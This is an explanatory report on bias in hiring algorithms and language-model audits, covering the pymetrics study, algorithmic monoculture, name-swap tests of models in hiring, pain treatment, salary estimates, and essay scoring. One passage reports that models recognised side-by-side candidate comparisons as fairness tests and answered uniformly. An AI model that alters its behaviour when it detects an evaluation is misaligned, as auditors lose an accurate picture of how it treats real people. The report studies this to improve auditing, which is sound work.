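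The flagged positions received 25.9% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but that is the share of applications.) If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as it recommended the most-selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications, an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

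How can gaps this large vanish from a pooled figure? The researchers suggest imagining a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 1,000 applicants from each group for each job, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
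| Warehouse job | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 350 (35%) | 550 (55%) | 0.64 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,050 (52.5%) | 1,050 (52.5%) | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio shows no disparity, but a Black applicant for the finance job has a much lower chance than a white one. White applicants for the warehouse job are also at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.71.

The real records contain few reversals this stark, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution seems to matter more. A gap of 29 points on a quarter of Black applicants' applications averages out to about 7 points across all of them, close to the pooled gap of 6 points between Black and white applicants. An average of that size can result from very unequal treatment in some jobs and little or none in others. Pooling within an occupation also hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematical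 jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81 overall, but one in six of those positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in no job. Suppose a tool recommends 70% of warehouse applicants and 30% of finance applicants, regardless of group. If 80% of group A's applicants want the warehouse job and 80% of group B's want the finance job, the pooled rates are 62% and 38%, a ratio of 0.61. A vendor's pooled ratio can therefore either hide a disparity or create one. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, selection rates are compared one job at a time, which avoids the problem.

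Adverse impact satisfies only the first of the three steps in a disparate-impact case under Title VII, so adverse impact in 82 positions does not necessarily mean 82 violations. The employer could still defend the games by showing that they predict job performance, and Bommasani and colleagues had no performance data to check this. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well. Some of the positions may fall outside American law, since only about 55% of the employers are in North America and the most common city in the data is London.

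Because of the same gap in the data, it is also unclear whether the scores are statistically biased. If people who play alike are equally good at the job whatever their race, the scores could be calibrated and the disparities would reflect a real difference between applicants. But the games could be mismeasuring people if risk-taking with balloons depends more on money than on temperament. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, leans toward the second explanation in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*. She says that someone at the poverty line has different reasons for caution than someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees on whom pymetrics trained its models were not very diverse. But she calls her explanation about poverty a guess and says the study has no causal evidence.

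Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants, probably in part because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect demographic data. The count of affected applications is therefore almost certainly too low, as Bommasani and colleagues say. The 10.6% figure is harder to judge, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who do not, and positions with too few applicants of known race to test may differ from the rest.

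### Rejection by every employer

Pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for any application within the next 330 days, so someone who applies to two companies that use pymetrics in that period plays the games only once. The companies may score that gameplay with different models, but Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies sharing a model would get identical scores, though few people in the data did so.

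Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. The worry is that it leads to systemic rejection, in which one person is turned down everywhere they apply. Some people will be unlucky everywhere under any system, so the researchers needed a baseline, and they chose the rate that would result if every decision were independent of the others. For someone who applies to *k* positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, that is

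P(rejected by all) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

They averaged this over everyone who had submitted the same number of applications. In effect, the calculation replaces one person's four results with those of four strangers, one applicant for each of the four positions.

If every position had the average selection rate of 58.2%, the formula would give a 3% chance of getting no recommendation for people who applied to four positions, and about 2 in 10,000 for those who applied to ten. In the pymetrics records, the rates were 10% and 4%. The 4% figure, which the press has quoted most, is weaker because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it describes about 20 people, whereas the 10% figure describes about 3,600. But at every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than the study's own baseline, which uses the actual selection rates.

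The shared vendor may not have caused the excess, because the independence baseline in effect assumes that applicants do not differ from one another in any lasting way. Suppose that half of applicants pass any employer's screen 80% of the time and the other half pass 36% of the time, perhaps because they are less qualified. The average pass rate is 58%, so the formula predicts that 3% will fail four screens in a row. The true figure is 8.5%, even if the four employers have no software in common.

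Bommasani and colleagues tested the baseline on data from a field experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for jobs at 108 large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The independence formula fit these data well. It predicted that 33.3% of fictitious applicants with four applications would hear from nobody, and 28.9% did. For those with ten applications, it predicted 6.4%, and the actual figure was 3.2%. Over the whole range, the differences were no larger than chance would explain.

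Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the excess may be specific to centralized screening. They list several differences between the samples: the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, it measured whether employers replied, which they did for about a quarter of applications, and the employers used an unknown mix of human and automated screening. A more basic difference is that Kline and his colleagues built their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing to each employer, whereas the people who played the pymetrics games differed as real people do. One would expect nearly independent outcomes for interchangeable applicants, whoever screened them. A better comparison would follow real people through employers that use different vendors, but nobody seems to have such data.

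The researchers also asked whether the people with no recommendations had simply applied for the wrong jobs. This question is unusually easy to answer for an algorithm, because anyone who has the algorithm can run it again. Pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs, and obtained results for 939 people. No one failed every model, and the least successful person got 52 recommendations, about 11% of the total.

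Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers ran a more realistic test that limited each person to models that had also screened people who applied for the same jobs as that person. The average person's set contained 145 models. The researchers then simulated applications by drawing models at random from each set. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This is the study's strongest evidence that different pymetrics models tend to reject the same people, because the researchers, not the applicants, chose how many models each person faced. The test cannot show whether those shared rejections were correct.

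In these results, "everywhere" means only the positions in the data that used pymetrics, and 84% of people applied to just one. The records do not include their applications to other employers or show who got a job.

### Whether discrimination law reaches the person rejected everywhere

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mentions Kyle Behm, an American whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition. Disability is a protected characteristic, so someone in his position has at least an arguable legal claim. If the algorithm had instead marked him down for a way of playing hiring games that was unconnected with illness, race, sex or any other protected characteristic, he would have been out of work for just as long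 but would have had no such claim.

American discrimination law protects only the traits listed in its statutes. A claim of disparate treatment would fail because nobody treated the applicant worse for a protected reason, and a claim of disparate impact would fail because people who score badly on the pymetrics games are not a protected group. British law lists more traits, but its list is also closed. The list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is open-ended, but it would be a stretch to call a pattern of play in a computer game a ground of discrimination comparable to social origin.

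An applicant rejected by several employers also has no obvious party to sue. Each employer was entitled to reject the applicant once, and none of them decided that the others should do the same. Regulators would have trouble noticing the pattern, because the EEOC's yearly counts of large employers' staff by demographic group cannot be used to follow one person from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can be used this way. They warn that a vendor's market share would be a poor substitute, because one company's models can be quite varied and different companies' models can reject the same people, particularly if they share training data.

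An audit limited to legal categories would have caught the racial disparities if it had examined one position at a time, but it would have missed systemic rejection completely, even if it had covered every position and every protected trait.

### The argument about arbitrary exclusion

In 2022, Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the pymetrics study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made an influential argument that this kind of exclusion is wrong even when it is not discrimination. They concede that an employer who interviews only people who like puns is being arbitrary but does not wrong the people she turns away, because she has no general duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently and they can apply elsewhere.

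They argue that scale changes this. When one algorithm screens for most of an industry, its quirks can keep the same person from being hired by one employer after another. The algorithm might have learned that graduates of a certain college make bad employees, because the few in its small training set happened to. Being shut out of most jobs is a serious harm whatever the reason, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even an accurate rule may not have a good enough one if its only merit is that it suits the employers. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) takes up the argument and describes this monoculture as a severe bottleneck, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach many different opportunities.

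Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. Developers can often build several models that perform equally well overall but make mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each find nine out of ten qualified applicants, but one rejects Alice and the other rejects Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, Alice and Juan each get through about half the time, and employers still find nine out of ten qualified applicants.

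Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job however the employers choose. Using many algorithms can even shut out someone they all rank highly. Suppose two firms each hire one person. One firm's algorithm ranks Ana first and Ben second, and the other's ranks Cara first and Ben second. Ben gets no job, though second place in a shared ranking would have got him one. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that even if a variety of algorithms gives more people a chance, this is not necessarily fairer. In their view, equal chances are fair when people have equal claims, as in a lottery, but some applicants are better qualified than others.

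I think this reply refutes the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, unless someone shows that monoculture also reduces the number of jobs.

It does less for Alice, who complains that she is qualified and that every employer makes the same mistake about her. Hedden and Raghavan concede that several independent algorithms will usually pick better people between them than one algorithm of the same quality, because one may rate highly a candidate whom another underrates. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of a job market with many firms. Hedden and Raghavan present the disadvantage of a single algorithm as a loss of information to employers, but the same loss excludes Alice.

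Monoculture also has an advantage in the model, because applicants on average end up at firms they like better when all the firms use one algorithm. Sending out many applications helps much more when the algorithms differ. Hedden and Raghavan consider this a mixed blessing, because wealthier people can generally send more.

They argue that the same people need not be excluded year after year, because any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance. This argument fits pymetrics less well, because it reuses an applicant's gameplay for 330 days. During that time, which is long for someone out of work, nothing she learns or achieves can change her score on a given model.

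They have a stronger case when they say that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than a mix of different ones. The pymetrics study, for example, depended on one company that held the records of 156 employers and could rerun its models on request.

Hedden and Raghavan prefer combining many algorithms, for instance by averaging their scores, to choosing among them at random. Averaging should reduce the number of mistakes, while randomizing spreads them across applicants. The two admit that it is unclear whether combining rival firms' algorithms is feasible. Neither remedy would do much for a person whom the games measured inaccurately, because every pymetrics model uses the same stored gameplay data. That person would need to play the games again or find an employer that considers other evidence.

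## Changing only the name in tests of language models

The pymetrics records show that the software recommended Black applicants less often for some jobs, but not whether race was the reason, because the applicants also played the games differently. Auditors of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. They give a model the same résumé under two names, one more common among Black Americans and one more common among white Americans, and compare its answers. Economists devised this name-swap test for human employers, and Kline and his colleagues used it in their field experiment on 108 companies. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models*, Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School and his colleagues used the test after finding the impact ratio too imprecise to support strong conclusions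 about language models.

### How the test works

A test on hiring usually goes like this:

1. The auditor matches a job posting with a résumé that has no name on it.
2. The auditor makes two copies and puts a different name on each, leaving everything else identical.
3. The model judges each copy in a separate request, so it never compares the two.
4. The auditor repeats this for thousands of postings and counts how often both copies get a yes, both get a no, or only one gets a yes.

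Statisticians call a pair discordant when only one copy gets a yes. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white name succeeds, *c* the number in which only the Black name does, and *n* the number of all pairs. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

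χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone pushes this value above 3.84 no more than about 5% of the time.

Name-swap tests closely resemble proof of disparate treatment. The two sides in court often argue about how similar the compared workers are, but a name-swap test makes the two applicants identical except for their names. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described causation similarly, saying that a court should change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

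The resemblance has limits. The applicants are fictitious, so none of them has a legal claim. It is also unsettled in American law how far a pattern in a vendor's model can substitute for the employer's motive. British law requires less on this point because claimants need not prove intent.

### Fourteen models and the same job postings

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on 14 models from eight companies. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. The table shows five of the models, with impact ratios and McNemar values calculated from the published counts and callback rates.

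| Model | Average callback rate | Gap, white minus Black (points) | Only white name gets a yes | Only Black name gets a yes | McNemar χ² | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 186 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 143 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
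| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 104 | 0.98 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. All 13 later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The researchers ran the same test for sex on 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

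Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train prejudice out of their models first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but their panel has only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo, so they cannot separate a change over time from that model's quirks. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about the same as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues reported for human employers, although Gao and colleagues say it exceeds the one economists found. Because human employers replied to only about a quarter of applications, their gap meant that Black applicants lost roughly one reply in twelve, compared with about one favorable response in 43 from GPT-3.5-turbo, which responded favorably to nearly everyone.

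### One gap, two legal verdicts

Suppose a model advances 51.5% of applicants with Black names and 48.5% of identical applicants with white names. The gap is 3 points and the impact ratio is 48.5 / 51.5 = 0.94, well above four-fifths. An auditor working under New York's Local Law 144 would publish that ratio without comment. At an average callback rate of 50%, the gap would have to reach about 11 points before the ratio fell to 0.8.

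Disparate treatment has no such tolerance. On this theory the 3-point gap is a serious matter, since the name alone explains it.

The ratio also depends on the share of candidates the model advances. Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 25% of candidates, favoured women by 5.80 points. If 25% is the average of the two sexes, the model advanced about 27.9% of women and 22.1% of men, a ratio of 0.79. This is the only result in the study that would fail the four-fifths rule, and the same 5.80-point gap would have passed easily if the model had advanced 50% of candidates.

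A 3-point gap would usually be too small to detect statistically in an employer's own records. With 500 real applicants from each group, z would be about 0.9, so chance could easily produce the gap. It would take more than 2,000 from each group to reach a z of 2. A disparate-impact claim against an employer that large is possible, but the lawyers would argue over whether 3 points matters in practice.

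The gap now favours Black applicants, but Title VII protects white applicants under the same standard. Until 2025, some federal appeals courts required claimants from majority groups to show "background circumstances", meaning extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued Ohio's Department of Youth Services after it gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian candidate, demoted her and put a gay man in her old job. She lost in the lower courts because she had not shown such circumstances. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the department had discriminated against Ames.

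After *Ames*, a white applicant whom an employer rejects on the advice of Llama-3.1-8B does not have to prove more than a Black applicant rejected on the advice of GPT-3.5-turbo. Either would still struggle to show that the name decided their own case. A rough approximation is that all the pairs in the less common direction are due to chance, and that chance produces equally many in the other direction. On that assumption, of the 953 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo rejected only the Black-named candidate, chance accounts for 443 and race for the other 510, or 54%. The gap between the two directions is larger for Llama-3.1-8B, but the individual case is weaker, because race accounts for only 723 of the 2,183 pairs in which it rejected only the white-named candidate, about a third.

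### What a model does when nothing changes

Gao and colleagues did not measure the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the auditor runs the same input again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it for medical decisions. They gave a model 16 invented patient cases and had it work through each one ten times, from triage to prescription. On average, 8.7% of its decisions differed between any two runs of the same case. Decisions about intensive care differed in 2.2% of comparisons, while decisions about whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria, differed in 17.9%. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

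Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes with the name. A flip rate of 9% sounds alarming, but it means little for a model whose answers change 9% of the time anyway. One might conclude that a flip rate no higher than the noise floor clears the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues show with a short piece of algebra why it does not. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of a yes under the two names. The expected flip rate is

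p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The flip rate is how often the answer changes when the name changes. It equals the average noise floor for the two names, which is how often the answer changes when the same prompt is rerun, plus the square of the name's effect. Because the effect is squared, a small one barely raises the flip rate. If one name gets a yes 60% of the time and the other 50%, the average noise floor is 49% and the flip rate is 50%, so a 10-point disadvantage adds only one point.

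McNemar's test does much better with the same data because it uses the direction of each flip. Out of 1,000 such pairs, about 300 would favour the first name and 200 the second, so χ² would be about 20, far more than chance would be likely to produce. The test also needs only one run per name. But opposite effects can cancel, so *b* and *c* may be equal if a model favours Black names for warehouse jobs and white names for office jobs.

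GPT-oss-120b could be such a case, or it could just be noisy. Its gap was close to zero, yet 2,803 of its 24,024 pairs were discordant. Since it said yes to only 13% of candidates, roughly 45% of those who got a yes were paired with a candidate who differed only in name and got a no. Gao and colleagues treated the answers as deterministic because they set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this assumption safe for three of the four models that they ran on their own computer at that setting, but a model that they reached through a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Without repeat runs, we can't tell how many of the 2,803 differences the names caused.

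### Pain treatment and a name that misled

In American medicine, Black and Hispanic patients receive less treatment for pain than white patients, so a model that learned from medical records and textbooks might repeat the pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether extended reasoning was on. Each model read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioid treatment. The patients were men and women of four races, identified either by a label or by name, and the researchers compared each with a white man who had the same symptoms.

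None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With a weaker correction applied within each configuration, six did, and all six favoured Black patients. Changing the patient's identity typically altered the answer only half a percentage point more often than running the same prompt again.

This null result is strong for pain ratings, since every difference was demonstrably smaller than one point on the ten-point scale, but weaker for opioids. In the 50 cases that a clinician had written, the right answer was always to offer an opioid at the low dose, so these cases cannot reveal a model that wrongly refuses one group or wrongly offers opioids to another when refusal is correct. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to the white man at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered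 one more often. In each of the researchers' own six cases, Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same pain rating regardless of identity, so its perfect score there may show only that it ignored the details.

The researchers used two names for each group. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than the white man's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker and 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against white men. The difference between the names is small, and Young and Matthews did not test it formally, but checking for it took no extra effort.

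Human employers seem less sensitive than language models to particular names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analyzed employers' responses to 76 first names and found that the race and sex a name suggests explain nearly all the variation in responses between names.

### Whether a name signals race to a model

An auditor who changes a name assumes that the model treats the name as a sign of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for advice on health, salaries or the law. The prompts indicated race by name, by explicit statement, by dialect, or through earlier conversations that people of that race had held with a chatbot.

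Different cues often gave conflicting results. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, and both differences were statistically significant. The same was true for men and women in eight of the nine. An auditor using a single cue would have got a direction that conflicted with the results from most of the other cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

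Names did fairly well in this comparison. They rarely contradicted the majority, and three lists of names with little overlap produced almost identical results. But names were a weak signal when the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of prompts with typically Black names, depending on the list, and for over 99% of prompts that said the user was Black. For Llama 3.1, the figure with names was at most 11.2%. A model's guess may not match whatever influences its advice, but where the guess measurably affected the advice, its effect was larger than that of the race the researchers had meant to convey.

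When a test that changes only the name finds no gap, the model may treat Black and white people alike, or the names may not have signaled race to it. Names also signal other traits, such as age and social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public set of test profiles, warns that Hispanic-sounding names do not isolate race.

A résumé without a name can still reveal the applicant's ethnic background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 nameless Australian résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background about three-quarters of the time, and every time when the clues were explicit. With only faint clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. The models' scores for job suitability changed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so knowing an applicant's background did not visibly lead them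 to penalize it.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

Chen and Xiao also asked models to choose between two résumés, only one of which included the community section. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and the impact ratio was 0.39 relative to an Anglo-Australian comparison group, which looks like severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared.

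An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting 40,726 responses from five models. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings of Black applicants were slightly higher, by about half as much as in the original study. A further round of data was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

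The order of the list did affect rankings. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places out of four, at least as much as any effect of race that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. They also found an error in their own check on the wording of the prompt. Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had received different applications. With the applications matched, the gap was 0.01.

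Their test also raises doubts about transparent audits, in which a model sees otherwise identical candidates side by side. When the researchers asked the models what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without prompting. They ranked the candidates in every such set equally, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. When the researchers mixed in candidates of different quality to hide the comparison, the models flagged a possible test 2% of the time. A transparent audit may therefore show only that the model recognizes the candidates as identical. Gao and colleagues' method, which shows one candidate at a time, is less exposed to this problem.

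The results also depend on the difficulty of the cases and the language of the test. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how urgently police should respond to emergency calls that mentioned or omitted a cue such as Islamic dress. The cues changed the answers when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous, and hardly at all when it was clear. Gender made more difference in Mandarin, and race made more difference in English. An auditor who tests only clear cases in one language can therefore find little bias, whether or not they intended to.

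### Salaries and summaries

Hiring involves several decisions, and a model that passes a test on one can fail on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions each, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, titles such as "Mr.", pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert.

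In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for men, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for men. In Gao and colleagues' test, the same model favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points. Both results can be right, because the tasks and cues differ. But an auditor who looked only at interviews would have reported a bias in favour of women and missed the higher salary estimates for men.

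The descriptive words make the salary gap harder to classify legally. Using 300 of the résumés and four of the models, the researchers varied the words and the identity cues separately. The masculine words raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. With the words held constant, the masculine name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The effect of these identity cues resembles disparate treatment, since the model is responding to sex itself. A preference for "decisive" over "empathetic" is closer to disparate impact. Either word is neutral on its face and anyone can use it, and the harm to women depends on how often real women and men describe themselves with each, which the study does not measure. The word lists came from a language model, and no human raters checked them.

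Some employers have a model summarize each résumé before a person or another model judges it. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million such summaries with four models. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. The names had little effect on the facts and more on the wording of the assessment, mostly in a minority of extreme cases.

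The researchers then had two models score candidates from 1 to 10. With the full résumé, some groups scored consistently higher than others. With only the fourth sentence, the assessment, the group differences vanished or became negligible, and an ordinary fairness audit would have reported an improvement. But changing the name on the same résumé moved one model's score by at least two points 14.0% of the time when it read only the assessment, compared with 5.4% when it read the full résumé. The impact ratio would be close to 1 even though candidates gained or lost points for a reason unrelated to the job.

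Instability in the model's output explains much of the change in its assessments when only the name changes. Of the résumés whose assessments changed most with the name, 72% to 88% also received very different assessments when the researchers ran the same name again.

### What a clean result licenses

When a name-swap test finds no significant difference, it supports the claim that, with the prompt and settings tested, swapping these names does not change the model's output by more than the smallest effect the test could detect. This is direct evidence against the simplest kind of disparate treatment, and an employer's ordinary records could seldom provide it. But a report of "no significant difference" means little unless the auditor also states that limit.

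An audit result for one configuration of a model does not carry over to another. Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma 3 model as a compressed copy on their own computer and as a fuller copy through a commercial service. The local copy recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6% of responses, and the commercial copy did so in 31%. The service also used different software, so compression may not be the cause, but a hospital that audited one copy and then switched to the other would be using an unaudited tool.

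A name-swap test that finds no difference also doesn't rule out disparate impact, because the test holds constant everything else that tends to differ between real groups. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a gap in their employment and accepts everyone else. If 10% of men and 30% of women have such a gap, the model accepts 90% of men and 70% of women, an impact ratio of 0.78. A name-swap test would find no discordant pairs. It also wouldn't show whether people with gaps do the job worse, which a court would need to know at the second step of a disparate-impact case.

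The largest differences in these studies were between models, not between names. Given the same 50 cases, Llama 3.2 recommended the high dose for the white man in 93% of responses, and the local copy of Gemma 3 did so in 6%. In the hiring tests, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates and GPT-oss-120b advanced 13%, although the postings and candidates came from the same set. GPT-oss-120b then advanced 45% in the test on sex, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the change. Strictness explains some of these differences, and an employer can adjust it. Young and Matthews also caution that the low dose is not a standard of care. But a patient's treatment or an applicant's chance of an interview can depend far more on which model an institution buys than on the race or sex the model infers.

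Comparing protected groups cannot detect this, because each model may treat Black and white patients the same. A patient harmed by an unsuitable dose might sue for negligence, but rejected job applicants, such as those turned down by every employer using pymetrics, would usually have no claim.

Nghiem and colleagues suggest an inexpensive partial check. An employer can run every résumé twice under the same name and have a person review those whose results differ, without needing to know anyone's race. This would have caught about three-quarters or more of the résumés whose assessments changed most with the name. It would not catch a model that makes the same bad decision every time.

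## Essay scores from language models for native and non-native writers

Trained raters have already scored many thousands of essays, so an auditor can have a language model score the same essays and check whether equally good ones get equal marks regardless of who wrote them. This is a direct test of measurement invariance, provided that the human scores are fair. The auditors who swapped names on résumés could check only whether identical applicants got the same answer, because nobody knew which applicants deserved an interview.

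### Comparing essays that human raters scored the same

Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, describe several versions of the test. The simplest uses the human score as a stand-in for the essay's true quality. Suppose a model scores 100 essays by native speakers of English and 100 by other writers, all of which human raters gave a 3 or a 4:

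| Human score | Native essays | Model's average | Non-native essays | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 3.0 | 60 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 4.0 | 40 | 3.7 |
| Both | 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 3.1 |

The model's average is 0.5 points lower for non-native writers. Human raters also scored them lower, by 0.2 points (3.4 against 3.6). The other 0.3 points remain when the human score is the same. With more groups and more marks, a regression does the same job:

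model score = a + b·H + c·N + d·(H × N)

H is the human score, and N is 1 for a non-native writer and 0 for a native one. Since c is −0.3 and d is zero, every non-native essay loses 0.3 points. If the model marked down only the better non-native essays, d would be negative. The coefficients c and d correspond to the differences in intercept and loading that indicate DIF in an ordinary test question.

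When several raters have scored each essay, an auditor can instead use a Rasch model, which treats the raters like questions on a test, some harsher than others:

log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = essay quality − rater severity − difficulty of step k

The auditor then estimates the language model's severity for each group of writers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes such methods under the name differential rater functioning.

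Errors by the human raters can produce a gap even when the model is fair. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays. If it is 0.8, the best estimate of an essay's quality lies a fifth of the way from its human score to its group's average. In the example, a native essay with a human score of 3 then has an estimated quality of about 3.12 and a non-native one about 3.08, so a fair model would show a gap of 0.04. The gap would be wider if the groups' averages were further apart.

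An auditor can also check calibration by reversing the comparison, taking essays with the same model score and comparing their human scores. Because the model also makes errors, a fair model can seem to score the higher-scoring group too high in one comparison and too low in the other.

### GPT-4o and American school essays

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 561 were not native English speakers. In separate sessions, the model guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether English was the writer's first language, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

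GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, and 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed the language background of nearly every writer and was right 82% of the time, but always answering "native" would have done better because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that strategy on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and it was right 86% of the time.

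Gender made little difference to the scores. When GPT-4o had correctly identified writers as native or non-native, the regression implies an average error of about 0.71 points for non-native writers and 0.29 for native writers. When it had misidentified them or was unsure, the errors were 0.37 for non-native writers and 0.46 for native writers.

Yang and colleagues suspect that demographic associations influence the model's scoring. But the scoring session did not include the model's guess about whether the writer was native, and essays that are easy to recognize as non-native probably have more unusual phrasing and more mistakes. Those features could affect the score even if the model draws no conclusion about the writer. The extra error for correctly identified non-native writers was significant on three topics, absent or unclear on two, and reversed on one. Yang and colleagues also do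 not say whether a positive error means a mark that is too low or too high, which would matter to a student contesting a mark.

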